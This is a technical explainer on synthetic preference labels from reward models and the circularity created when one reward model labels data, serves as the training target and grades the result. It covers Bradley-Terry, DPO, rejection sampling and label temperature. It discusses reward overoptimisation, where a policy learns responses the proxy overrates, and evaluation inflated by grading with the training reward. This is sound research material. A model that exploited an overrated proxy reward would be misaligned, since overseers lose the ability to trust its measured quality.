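# Synthetic preference labels from a reward model, and the circularity they create

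## Preference labels, reward models and the three uses of one reward

Language models learn much of their behaviour as assistants from comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes responses like the winner more probable. A developer can also use a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a single numerical score, to score both responses and record the higher-scoring one as preferred. That record is called a synthetic preference label. Such labels are cheap but awkward, because the same reward model often also supplies the score that training maximises, and sometimes the score used to measure whether training worked.

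Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label for the preferred response. The label is purely relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

To get from scores to labels, or back again, one needs a rule connecting the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each response a reward r(x,y) and sets

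P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)).

The probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response wins with probability 0.5. The response with the higher reward wins with probability of about 0.52 when the difference is 0.1, 0.73 when it is 1, and 0.95 when it is 3.

Bradley-Terry is a substantive assumption when applied to people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions under which it holds: every response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to each response and picks the one with the larger total, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. A Gaussian distribution would give a slightly different formula. When a program draws labels from the Bradley-Terry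 formula, the labels follow it by construction, even if human preferences don't.

### Fitting a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers add an output layer that produces one number and then adjust the parameters, written φ, until the scores r_φ(x,y) account for a set of human comparisons. For each pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the loss is

−log σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l)).

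A reward model's loss on a pair is 0.31 if it scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

A typical preference dataset has far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. Each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public leaderboard on which 130 chatbots were compared more than 1.7 million times. A reward model works with the sparser data by predicting scores from features of the text. Its score for a new response is therefore an extrapolation from people's judgements of other responses, and so is any synthetic label based on that score.

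The comparisons also fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the gaps between those scores, and therefore the win probabilities, unchanged. A score of 4 on a medical question and a score of 2 on a request for a poem don't show which response is better.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still uses a Bradley-Terry reward model as the main training signal for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the response.

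### What training against a reward produces

A language model, regarded as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to a prompt, is a policy. Training against a reward begins from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that has already learned from example responses. The standard objective is

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the strength of the penalty on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that this penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

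This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call this distribution π°. Its definition lets one write the reward as β log(π°(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put that into the objective, and for each prompt everything collapses to β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π°). The policy has no influence over the first term, and the second is at its best, namely zero, when π equals π°.

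So the best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities shifted towards responses with higher reward. For example, if there are only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 10 per cent and its reward is one point higher, its probability rises to about 23 per cent at β = 1 and about 86 per cent at β = 0.25. The undetermined constant in each prompt's rewards does not affect the best policy, because it cancels between the exponential and Z(x).

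Until 2023 the usual way to approach this solution was to fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it, updating the policy according to the scores its responses received. Rafailov and colleagues then introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO relies on the fact that every policy is the best policy for some reward. Up to a constant for the prompt, that reward is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so a response has a high implied reward if the policy has made it much more likely than the reference policy did. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two such rewards, in which Z(x), the one quantity that is hard to compute, cancels. DPO can therefore fit the policy to preference pairs as one would fit a reward model, using the implied rewards as the scores. Given enough data and labels that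 follow Bradley-Terry, it arrives at the same tilted distribution.

The reward in that distribution is the one the labels are based on. Rafailov and colleagues had human labels in mind, so in their case it is the annotators' true reward, r*. If a reward model produced the labels, it is r_φ.

### Labelling, optimising and grading

In such a procedure, a reward can supply the labels, serve as the target that policy training in effect maximises, and score the finished policy. One model can easily end up in all three roles, though it doesn't have to.

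In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) fitted an 11-billion-parameter reward model to human comparisons. On held-out comparisons, it matched the human choice 73 per cent of the time for summaries and 70 per cent for assistant dialogue. They used it to label new pairs of responses, then trained a smaller policy on those labels. They also used the same reward model to choose which checkpoint to keep from each training run and to produce one of the grades, which they call the "proxy reward". They added three other graders: a different reward model fitted to the same human data, a large language model with a few worked examples in its prompt, and human raters.

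On dialogue, the full method had a higher win rate against a fixed set of reference responses than DPO trained directly on the human pairs. The improvement was 35 percentage points when graded by the labelling model, 23 when graded by the other reward model and 17 when graded by the prompted language model. Human raters also preferred the full method, so the improvement was real, but its measured size depended heavily on the grader and was largest with the model that had produced the labels. In another variant, the reward model labelled pairs sampled from the starting policy. On summaries, all three automatic graders placed this variant above DPO on human pairs, but human raters scored it slightly lower, at 3.74 against 3.84 on a five-point scale, and picked it as the best of three summaries half as often.

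Two different things can be circular here.

When the labelling reward is also the optimisation target, the process is circular because the synthetic labels add no new information about what people prefer. Each label depends only on r_φ and perhaps a random draw. The dataset can record the higher-scoring response as the winner, sample the winner with the Bradley-Terry probability, or store the probability itself. Even millions of such pairs provide information only about r_φ and nothing further about r*. A response that r_φ overrates tends to win its comparisons, and the policy learns to produce more like it. Using the same reward for both purposes is almost unavoidable, since training on a model's labels is a way of optimising that model's reward. This is not a fault in itself, because it amounts to an indirect form of reinforcement learning against r_φ, with the same benefits and the same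 exposure to overoptimisation, in which r_φ keeps rising while r* stalls or falls.

When the grading reward is also the optimisation target, the circularity limits what a higher score can show. If a policy is trained to raise r_φ, a higher r_φ score shows that the optimiser works. It is evidence of improvement on r* only to the extent that r_φ and r* still agree on the new policy's responses, and that agreement is in doubt. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem whenever a developer reports the training reward as the result. The problem is easier to overlook with synthetic labels because the reward model is no longer visible once the dataset exists, and someone who later downloads the pairs may grade with the same model without knowing it.

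A second grader is more useful the less it has in common with the first. Liu and colleagues' second reward model learned from the same human comparisons as the first, so it can share any mistake that comes from those data. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of preference training for image generators, separates its graders more fully. It builds the preference data with a text-recognition program that checks how well an image satisfies its prompt, then tests the trained model with different tools that play no part in training.

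### Two reasons for using synthetic labels

One reason is the cost of human preference data. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, and reports that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Many teams therefore use AI feedback or reward models trained by others. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to those of the starting model 71 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for a policy trained on human labels, and had no significant preference between the two trained policies. Because people judged the summaries, this result avoids the circularity of evidence.

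The other reason is research. Someone testing whether a learning method works may prefer an annotator whose preferences are known exactly and who can relabel the same data under different conditions. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a set of simulated annotators for this purpose. They wanted to compare methods cheaply and apply the lessons to human data, and state that they did not aim to train a good model on simulated data. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), on reinforcement learning from comparisons, is a purer case because its labels are Bradley-Terry draws based on a known reward, which the learning agent never sees.

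In training, r_φ stands in for human judgement, so any gap between the two is a defect. In a controlled experiment, the researcher can define r_φ as the true reward. Grading with r_φ is then correct, because the experiment tests whether the method recovers the reward behind the labels. Such a result doesn't show that people would like the trained model.

### Reward models and prompted judges

Much synthetic preference data comes from a general-purpose language model that is given instructions and both responses in a prompt and picks one. Lee and colleagues, for example, took the probabilities their model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token and used them as the label. They ran each pair twice, swapped the order of the responses the second time, and averaged the results, because the order alone could shift the preference.

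A reward model that scores responses one at a time is unaffected by the order in which they are presented, and its scores always rank the responses to a prompt consistently. Prompted judges guarantee neither property. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found position effects on over 96 per cent of instructions when GPT-3.5-Turbo compared sets of three models, and a higher rate of consistent verdicts with GPT-4-Turbo. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as well as cases where the response with the lower rating wins the direct comparison. Single scores cannot reproduce a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes one reward behind the labels, only approximates a judge's preferences. The two kinds of labeller can overlap, though. Liu and colleagues' model read both responses together, like a judge, but had been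 fitted to human comparisons, and they recovered a score for a single response by comparing it with a fixed baseline.

The circularity does not depend on the kind of labeller. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models with labels derived from prompted judges, names circularity as a possible objection to its own design. It responds that only one of the 19 models tested helped produce the labels, and that people verified every label.

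Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect in *Preference Leakage*. They trained copies of a small model on data from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, had both of those models judge the results, and calculated how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The excess averaged 23.6 per cent when the students had trained on text the judge had written, and 5.2 per cent when the judge had only labelled pairs of responses, which the students learned from through DPO. The second figure is the relevant one for synthetic labels, but it is weak evidence because it rests on one pair of judges and one student model. A comparison in which the students were not trained on the judges' data also gave −2.7 per cent, which suggests that a few points either way may be noise.

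## How response pairs are drawn

A synthetic label compares two responses, so a developer must first obtain them. The labelling reward r_φ may play no part in this step, or it may select both responses before labelling them. How the pair is drawn determines which of r_φ's scores affect the policy.

### From existing datasets to fresh samples

The easiest source of response pairs is an existing preference dataset. Its responses usually come from a mixture of other models, and a developer can either keep the recorded labels or replace them with labels from r_φ. The two sets of labels can differ considerably. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran a separate reward model over five open datasets. In four of them, it scored the recorded winner higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. The fifth, which contains only code, had fewer disagreements, perhaps because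 errors in code are easier to spot. These figures don't show which label was wrong in each disagreement, because the reward model makes mistakes and so can the recorded labels, some of which came from GPT-4 and others from averaged ratings.

The same researchers then built a mixture called UltraMix from all five datasets, partly by dropping pairs whose labels conflicted with the reward model's scores. UltraMix is 30 per cent smaller than the best of the five and gave better results on key benchmarks. Such filtering lets a reward model influence a dataset's labels without producing any, because the remaining labels mostly match its scores.

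A developer who wants responses like the policy's own can sample them from the starting model. In the simplest version, the model writes two responses to each prompt and r_φ labels the pair.

A more selective version samples n responses, scores them all, and pairs the highest with the lowest. On average, the highest of n independent samples is at the n/(n+1) quantile of the model's own score distribution, and the lowest is at 1/(n+1). These are the 67th and 33rd percentiles with two samples, the 80th and 20th with four, and roughly the 98th and 2nd with 64, so the first few extra samples widen the gap most. Picking the top score also favours responses that r_φ happens to overrate. West-of-N uses such pairs as additional training data for the reward model itself.

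A tournament gets more pairs from the same samples by pairing the winners of each round until one response remains. Eight responses give four pairs in the first round and seven in total, and n responses give n/2 and n − 1. The later pairs involve only earlier winners, so high-scoring responses appear more often in the dataset. The overall winner of eight appears three times, always as the chosen response, while each first-round loser appears once. Liu and colleagues found that running the full tournament always raised the labelling model's own score for the trained policy, but did not always raise the grade from a separate prompted model.

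All of these methods draw the responses once, before training starts. On-policy sampling instead draws new pairs from the policy as it changes, usually in repeated rounds of sampling, labeling, and training.

### Rejection sampling

Liu and colleagues developed statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) to get the benefit of pairs from a better policy without training one first. They argue that anyone estimating the best policy should ideally learn from pairs that policy produced. The best policy for the true reward is unavailable, so they aim for π_φ, the tilted distribution that is best under r_φ.

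Nobody can sample from π_φ directly, because its normalising constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rejection sampling instead draws y from the reference policy and keeps it with probability π_φ(y|x) / (M · π_ref(y|x)), where M is the smallest number that keeps this ratio at or below one for every response. The chance of drawing y and then keeping it is π_φ(y|x)/M. Since M is the same for every response, the kept responses follow π_φ.

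By the formula for the tilted distribution, the ratio π_φ/π_ref equals exp(r_φ/β)/Z(x). It is largest for the response with the highest reward, r_max, so M is exp(r_max/β)/Z(x). The unknown Z(x) cancels, which leaves

probability of keeping y = exp((r_φ(x,y) − r_max)/β).

For each prompt, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Sample 64 candidates from the starting model.
2. Score each one by its log-odds of beating a baseline response, which is itself a random sample from the starting model.
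3. Take the highest score among the remaining candidates as r_max.
4. For each remaining candidate, draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and keep the candidate if u < exp((r_φ − r_max)/β).
5. Remove the kept candidates from the pool, recompute r_max, and repeat until there are eight.
6. Split the eight into four pairs and label each pair with the reward model.

The top candidate has a probability of one, so every pass keeps at least one response.

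How selective the procedure is depends on β. The table gives the probability of keeping a candidate on a single pass.

| Points below the top score | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | below 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1 | below 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 2 | below 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

As β grows without limit, every acceptance probability approaches one, so the scores stop mattering and the eight responses are ordinary samples from the starting model. As β approaches zero, each pass keeps only the top scorer, and eight passes collect the eight highest scores out of 64. Many developers, including the makers of Llama 2, call this rule "rejection sampling". Liu and colleagues interpret β as a measure of distrust in the reward model, to be set low only if the model is accurate. They used 0.5, which had the best win rate of the four values they tried, but the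 labelling model itself judged the wins.

The guarantee that the kept responses follow π_φ holds only as the number of candidates goes to infinity, and RSO draws only 64. If the starting model produces a response with probability p, that response appears on average 64p times among the candidates, and so at most 64p times among the eight kept. Eight ordinary samples would contain it 8p times on average, so RSO can make a response at most eight times as common. Under the tilted distribution, a rare response that scores two points above nearly everything else should become about 55 times as common at β = 0.5. Liu and colleagues also departed from the formula by sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which sharpens the starting distribution before any selection. In addition, the coefficient in their training loss was 0.05, which by the usual DPO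 formula corresponds to a far sharper tilt than the one used to select the pairs.

The extra computation is modest. Each prompt takes 67 comparisons, 63 to score the candidates and four to label the pairs. Sampling and ranking together took less than a tenth of the training time.

RSO uses r_φ twice, first to select responses and then to label them. A response that r_φ underrates rarely gets into a pair, so the labels contain little information about it. Most responses that do get in have high r_φ scores, including those that r_φ overrates.

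### Why the source matters

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't depend on where the two responses came from. With unlimited data covering every response, and a policy flexible enough to fit it, DPO would reach the same tilted distribution from any source of pairs. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the source can affect the result.

Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt, A, B and C, and the dataset only ever compares A with B. The DPO loss then depends only on how probable A is relative to B, so a policy that gives C a probability of 0.01 can have exactly the same loss as one that gives it 0.9. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. It also shows that one training step raises the implied reward of a response in the data if that response wins more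 often than the current policy predicts. The size of the change is proportional to that discrepancy and to how often the response appears, so DPO corrects rare responses more slowly than common ones.

That analysis assumes training can adjust each response separately, but in a real network the responses share parameters. In the same paper's experiments, training on a single pair also raised the probability of a response that resembled the winner, and training on many pairs at once lowered the probability of many of the winners.

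Drawing response pairs from the starting model limits how far r_φ can influence the policy through synthetic labels. If the starting model never writes a particular excellent response, no pair contains it, and r_φ cannot directly promote it, however high its score would be. The same limit offers some protection, because r_φ also cannot directly promote strange text that it would overrate if the model never writes that text. Aggressive selection and on-policy sampling both loosen the limit, which can let r_φ promote more excellent responses but also more overrated ones.

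Selection matters in another way. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones, independently, from π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

This holds whether or not anyone's preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Comparing it with the earlier solution shows that DPO in effect maximises log(π_w/π_l). A developer can therefore change the optimisation target by changing how pairs are picked, without changing r_φ. Pairing the highest-scoring response in a batch with the lowest breaks the independence assumption, because both responses come from the same batch and the chosen one always scores higher. The formula is only a rough approximation for these pairs.

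### Chosen and rejected responses

In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, the quality of the chosen response mattered more than the size of the gap between the two responses. They collected five responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairs. Their main measure was a win rate judged by a language model and corrected for length. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, the win rate rose from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent when they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen one from second-worst to best. When they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 per cent.

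Wide gaps between chosen and rejected responses helped mostly because the chosen responses in those pairs tend to be better. In one test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses and swapped the rejected ones, which reduced the average gap from 3.5 points to 1.9 but lowered the win rate only from 33.0 to 31.6 per cent. They also cite Khaki and colleagues (2024), who found that pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

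These experiments used responses from other models, some of them presumably stronger than the one in training, so part of the gain may be imitation. Another of their results also suggests this. When the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, DPO with a small β reduces approximately to ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses, and the measured win rates were close, at 37.6 per cent for DPO and 35.8 per cent for supervised training. If a developer samples both responses from the model in training, that model has no stronger one to imitate. The chosen response can then be no better than the best of the n samples, and r_φ determines which sample is chosen.

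On-policy data also helped, but mainly when the chosen responses were strong. Mixing in 10 per cent on-policy data raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent with strong chosen responses, and from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent with weak ones.

### What on-policy sampling gains

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why fresh samples help. It studies policies of the form π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ·f(x,y)), where f lists numerical features of a response, so learning the policy means estimating the weights θ. The labels are drawn from a Bradley-Terry model based on the true reward.

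The central quantity is coverage, C, the smallest number for which the features of the target policy's responses vary at most C times as much, in every direction, as those of the sampling policy's. If the target policy often writes proofs and the starting model almost never does, C is large because the starting model's samples contain little evidence about proofs. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with R, the bound on how far the starting weights can be from the target's.

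The paper proves a lower bound for learners restricted to pairs from the starting model. In the worst case, no method can bring the error in θ below roughly √(C/n) with n pairs, so an error of ε requires about C/ε² pairs. The bound applies to any offline method, including DPO.

On-policy DPO is not subject to the bound because coverage improves during training. A first batch of roughly C pairs is enough to move the policy closer to the target. Samples from the new policy cover the target better, so the next batch yields a smaller error, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until the batch size limits it. With bounded rewards, the total is about R²/ε² or C·ln(R/ε) pairs, whichever is larger. For R = 7, C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors, the offline learner needs around 10 million pairs and the on-policy learner around 490,000, though both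 still need the first C pairs.

The paper also describes a compromise that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to make the features vary as informatively as possible. This version needs only two rounds, and its cost does not depend on C.

The proof assumes an exact labeller, whose labels follow the true reward. Otherwise, according to the paper, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences. If the labels come from r_φ, the theorem therefore describes faster convergence to the best policy under r_φ.

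*Coverage Improvement* used reward models to label pairs and other language models to grade the results, which avoids the most direct form of circularity. On summarisation, five rounds of on-policy DPO kept improving the policy, while with five passes over the first round's pairs, performance levelled off early and then declined. The on-policy run used five times as many distinct pairs, however, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from fresher pairs and how much from having more of them. On general chat, three on-policy rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate from 32.0 to 45.4 per cent. The off-policy version reached 41.3 per cent, so most of the gain did not require on-policy sampling.

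### Two pipelines

Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, a large open model from 2024, is an example of how developers combined these choices. Over 98 per cent of the data for its supervised and preference training was synthetic. Several intermediate versions of the model wrote responses to each prompt, and the developers added harder cases in which all the responses came from their best version. Where a known answer or a program could check the responses, as in mathematics, they paired a correct response with an incorrect one.

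Most prompts had no such check. In early rounds the developers asked a prompted language model to compare the two responses, repeated the question with the order swapped, and kept the pair only if both verdicts agreed. Later they switched to a reward model, which they had trained on about 10,000 human-annotated examples, because it was more accurate on RewardBench, a public test of how often a labeller picks the right response. In the "Chat-Hard" category, where the two responses are hard to tell apart, the reward model was right 87 per cent of the time and the prompted judge 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. The gap is partly due to a weak judge, since the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 models of the period scored between 60 and 81 per cent in the same category.

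During DPO, the developers saw the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fall, even when the chosen responses were good. To counter this, they added a supervised loss on the chosen responses, noting that the pairs did not come from the reference policy. They also used the reward model to find pairs whose chosen response was good enough to imitate, so the reward model further influenced the data.

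Some developers still use prompted judges. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese language models whose preference data pair the highest-scored response to each prompt with the lowest-scored. After supervised training, each model wrote four responses to every prompt. A general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, then scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10 or, on safety prompts, for safety from 1 to 5. The scores were whole numbers, so some responses tied, and the developers broke ties at random.

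They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best response scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy would not learn to prefer a certain length. About 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger. The thresholds removed any prompt on which all four responses were poor or about equally good, so the models got no preference training on those prompts.

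The developers only used helper models with open-source licences, which ruled out GPT, Claude and Llama models, and presumably also the many public reward models built on Llama. As a result, they used gpt-oss-120b for several jobs. It wrote most of the answers and reasoning used in supervised training, and filtered those examples by quality. It later labelled the preference pairs too, so it was largely scoring responses from models trained to imitate its own.

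## How scores become labels, and what training on them recovers

After a reward model scores two responses, the developer has to convert the scores into a label. Developers do this in several ways, which can produce very different policies from the same reward model and responses.

### Hard, sampled and soft labels

Δ is the score gap r_φ(x,y₁) − r_φ(x,y₂), and q is the label, where 1 means y₁ wins and 0 means y₂ wins.

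- A hard label always favours the higher score: q = 1 if Δ > 0, and q = 0 if Δ < 0.
- A sampled label is a random draw: q = 1 with probability σ(Δ), and q = 0 otherwise.
- A soft label is the probability itself: q = σ(Δ).

If y₁ scores one point higher than y₂, the hard label is 1, the soft label is 0.73, and a sampled label is 1 about 73 per cent of the time. The developers of LLM-jp-4 used hard labels, always recording the top-scoring response as the chosen one. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* uses sampled labels. Soft labels can also come from a prompted judge, and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the options as averaging the judge's verdicts over repeated queries, asking it for a numerical preference, or reading the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers.

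DPO compares the label with the policy's own prediction. Let m be the gap between the two implied rewards:

m = β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

The policy in effect predicts that y₁ wins with probability σ(m), and the loss on the pair is

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m).

When q = 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that minimising a logistic loss of this kind is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the label and the prediction, each treated as a distribution over two outcomes. With soft labels, the loss equals this divergence plus a constant, the entropy of the label, so even a perfect prediction has a positive loss.

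### Recovering the labelling reward

The slope of the loss with respect to m is σ(m) − q. With a soft label, q = σ(Δ), so the slope is zero only at m = Δ, where the gap in implied rewards equals the gap in scores. Sampled labels average to σ(Δ), so the expected loss has the same minimum, but each draw adds noise.

Suppose training reaches m = Δ for every pair of responses to a prompt. Moving the terms for each response to its own side gives

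β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − r_φ(x,y₁) = β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) − r_φ(x,y₂).

This holds for any two responses, so both sides equal a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the policy gives π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r_φ(x,y) + c(x))/β). The probabilities must sum to one, which forces exp(c(x)/β) to be 1/Z(x), and so

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_φ(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

This is the policy that reinforcement learning against r_φ would optimize toward with the same β. The derivation uses no human judgement, so the result holds however good or bad r_φ is.

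The result relies on the usual conditions for DPO, which *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) lists as Bradley-Terry preferences, an extremely large dataset and a fully flexible policy. Sampled and soft labels meet the first by construction, but no real language model meets the other two. The data need not compare every pair of responses, because score gaps add up, so comparing A with B and B with C also gives the gap between A and C. Every response must still connect to the others through some chain of comparisons.

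The same argument applies to a new reward model fitted to the labels. Its score gaps also converge to Δ, so it recovers r_φ(x,y) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant does not change the best policy.

### Label temperature

A developer can make sampled or soft labels more or less decisive by dividing the scores by a label temperature τ before applying the formula, so that the win probability is σ(Δ/τ). Training then reaches m = Δ/τ, and the policy becomes

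π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_φ(x,y)/(τβ)).

Only the product τβ appears, so dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as multiplying β by τ. Labels made at τ = 2 and a training run with β = 0.1 lead to the same best policy as labels made at τ = 1 and a run with β = 0.2. Someone who downloads a synthetic dataset without its temperature can't tell how strongly training with a given β will optimise r_φ. A refitted reward model has the same problem, since it returns r_φ/τ plus a constant.

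The choice matters because reward models differ widely in scale. In their chat experiments with soft labels, Kim and colleagues multiplied the score gaps by 100 before applying the formula. This is equivalent to a label temperature of 0.01, so an original gap of 0.03 gives a win probability of 0.95. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a study of learning from comparisons of imagined behaviour, instead rescales its labelling reward until the mean preference probability is 0.9. If every pair had the same gap, the rescaled gap would be about 2.2 points.

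The equivalence between τ and β holds for the best policy but not for the amount of data needed to find it. At a high temperature, sampled labels are close to coin flips. At a very low one, nearly every draw favours the higher score and reveals little about the size of the gap. For a single pair, a given number of draws gives the most precise estimate of Δ when the win probability is about 0.92, so a target of 0.9 is a sensible choice for sampled labels.

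### Why hard labels behave differently

Sampled labels become hard labels in the limit as τ approaches zero. Only the product τβ matters, so training on hard labels resembles training with β close to zero, whatever value the developer sets. With hard labels, the loss has no minimum at any finite gap, as the table shows for two responses whose scores differ by one point.

| Gap in implied rewards, m | Loss with a hard label | Loss with a soft label of 0.73 |
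|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.35 |

The soft-label loss is lowest at the correct gap of 1, while the hard-label loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The same happens across many pairs, because hard labels from r_φ never contradict one another and any learner that can represent r_φ can fit them all. Once it does, each doubling of its scores preserves the ranking and lowers the loss on every pair. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 produce the same hard labels as scores of 0, 1 and 100, so the labels can be used to recover how r_φ ranks the responses but not how far apart it scores them.

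Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a version of this for a policy with a separate parameter for each response, trained on data in which each response appears in only one pair. For any positive β, every policy that minimises the DPO loss in this setting makes the winner infinitely more likely than the loser, relative to the reference policy. Fisch and colleagues point out that β can slow the approach to this solution but cannot change the solution. At β = 0.1, a gap of 5 means training has multiplied the ratio of the two probabilities by e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹.

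The loss depends only on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, so it can approach zero while the winner's probability stays tiny, provided that the loser's is far smaller. The remaining probability can go to responses that nobody compared. Fisch and colleagues also study a toy policy that ignores word order. Training it on one pair steadily lowers an upper bound on the winner's probability and shifts probability towards text that repeats the single word that most distinguishes the winner from the loser. The Nemotron developers saw a milder version of this when the probabilities of good chosen responses fell during DPO.

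These proofs assume a policy with no other restrictions. Kim and colleagues note that the degeneracy applies only to unconstrained policies with a separate parameter for each response, and they avoid it in their own analysis by bounding the policy's weights. Real networks share parameters between responses, and developers stop training long before the loss reaches zero. But when training on hard labels stops early, the stopping point and the learning rate help determine how far the policy moves, and the formula with β no longer describes the final policy.

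Sampled labels can fail in the same way if there are too few of them. Fisch and colleagues observe that real datasets usually contain one label per pair, or at most a few, while policies have billions of parameters. A single sampled label is 0 or 1, like a hard label, and a flexible enough policy can fit it just as closely. Even with five draws on a pair whose scores differ by one point, all five agree about 21 per cent of the time. The recovery result depends on averaging over many draws, either on the same pair or across pairs that the network treats as similar. Soft labels avoid this problem because every pair comes with its own target probability.

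Near-ties are another difficulty. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17 per cent of pairs in the UltraFeedback datasets. A hard label must still name a winner, and the loss treats that pair like one with a clear winner. A soft label of 0.5 keeps the probability ratio between the two responses the same as in the reference policy. If the scores really are equal, equal learned rewards are correct under r_φ, although Nath and colleagues count it as a failure when DPO learns them.

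Giving every pair the same soft label partly fixes the problem with hard labels. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that identity preference optimisation (IPO), a popular variant of DPO, uses a fixed label of σ(1/2), or about 0.62. This keeps the learned gaps finite, but every pair has the same target, so the labels still leave out the size of the score gap.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that soft labels consistently produced better responses than hard labels, and attributes this to less overoptimisation. In its experiments, mixing the losses for the two possible winners, as the formula above does, fitted the preference probabilities much better than a method based on a weighted geometric average, but produced worse text. Recovering the labelling reward accurately is therefore a different goal from writing good responses, and whether that reward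 is right is a separate question.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The labelling reward scores them 0, 1 and 2, while their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The labelling reward correctly ranks B above A but overrates C by 2. Let β = 1.

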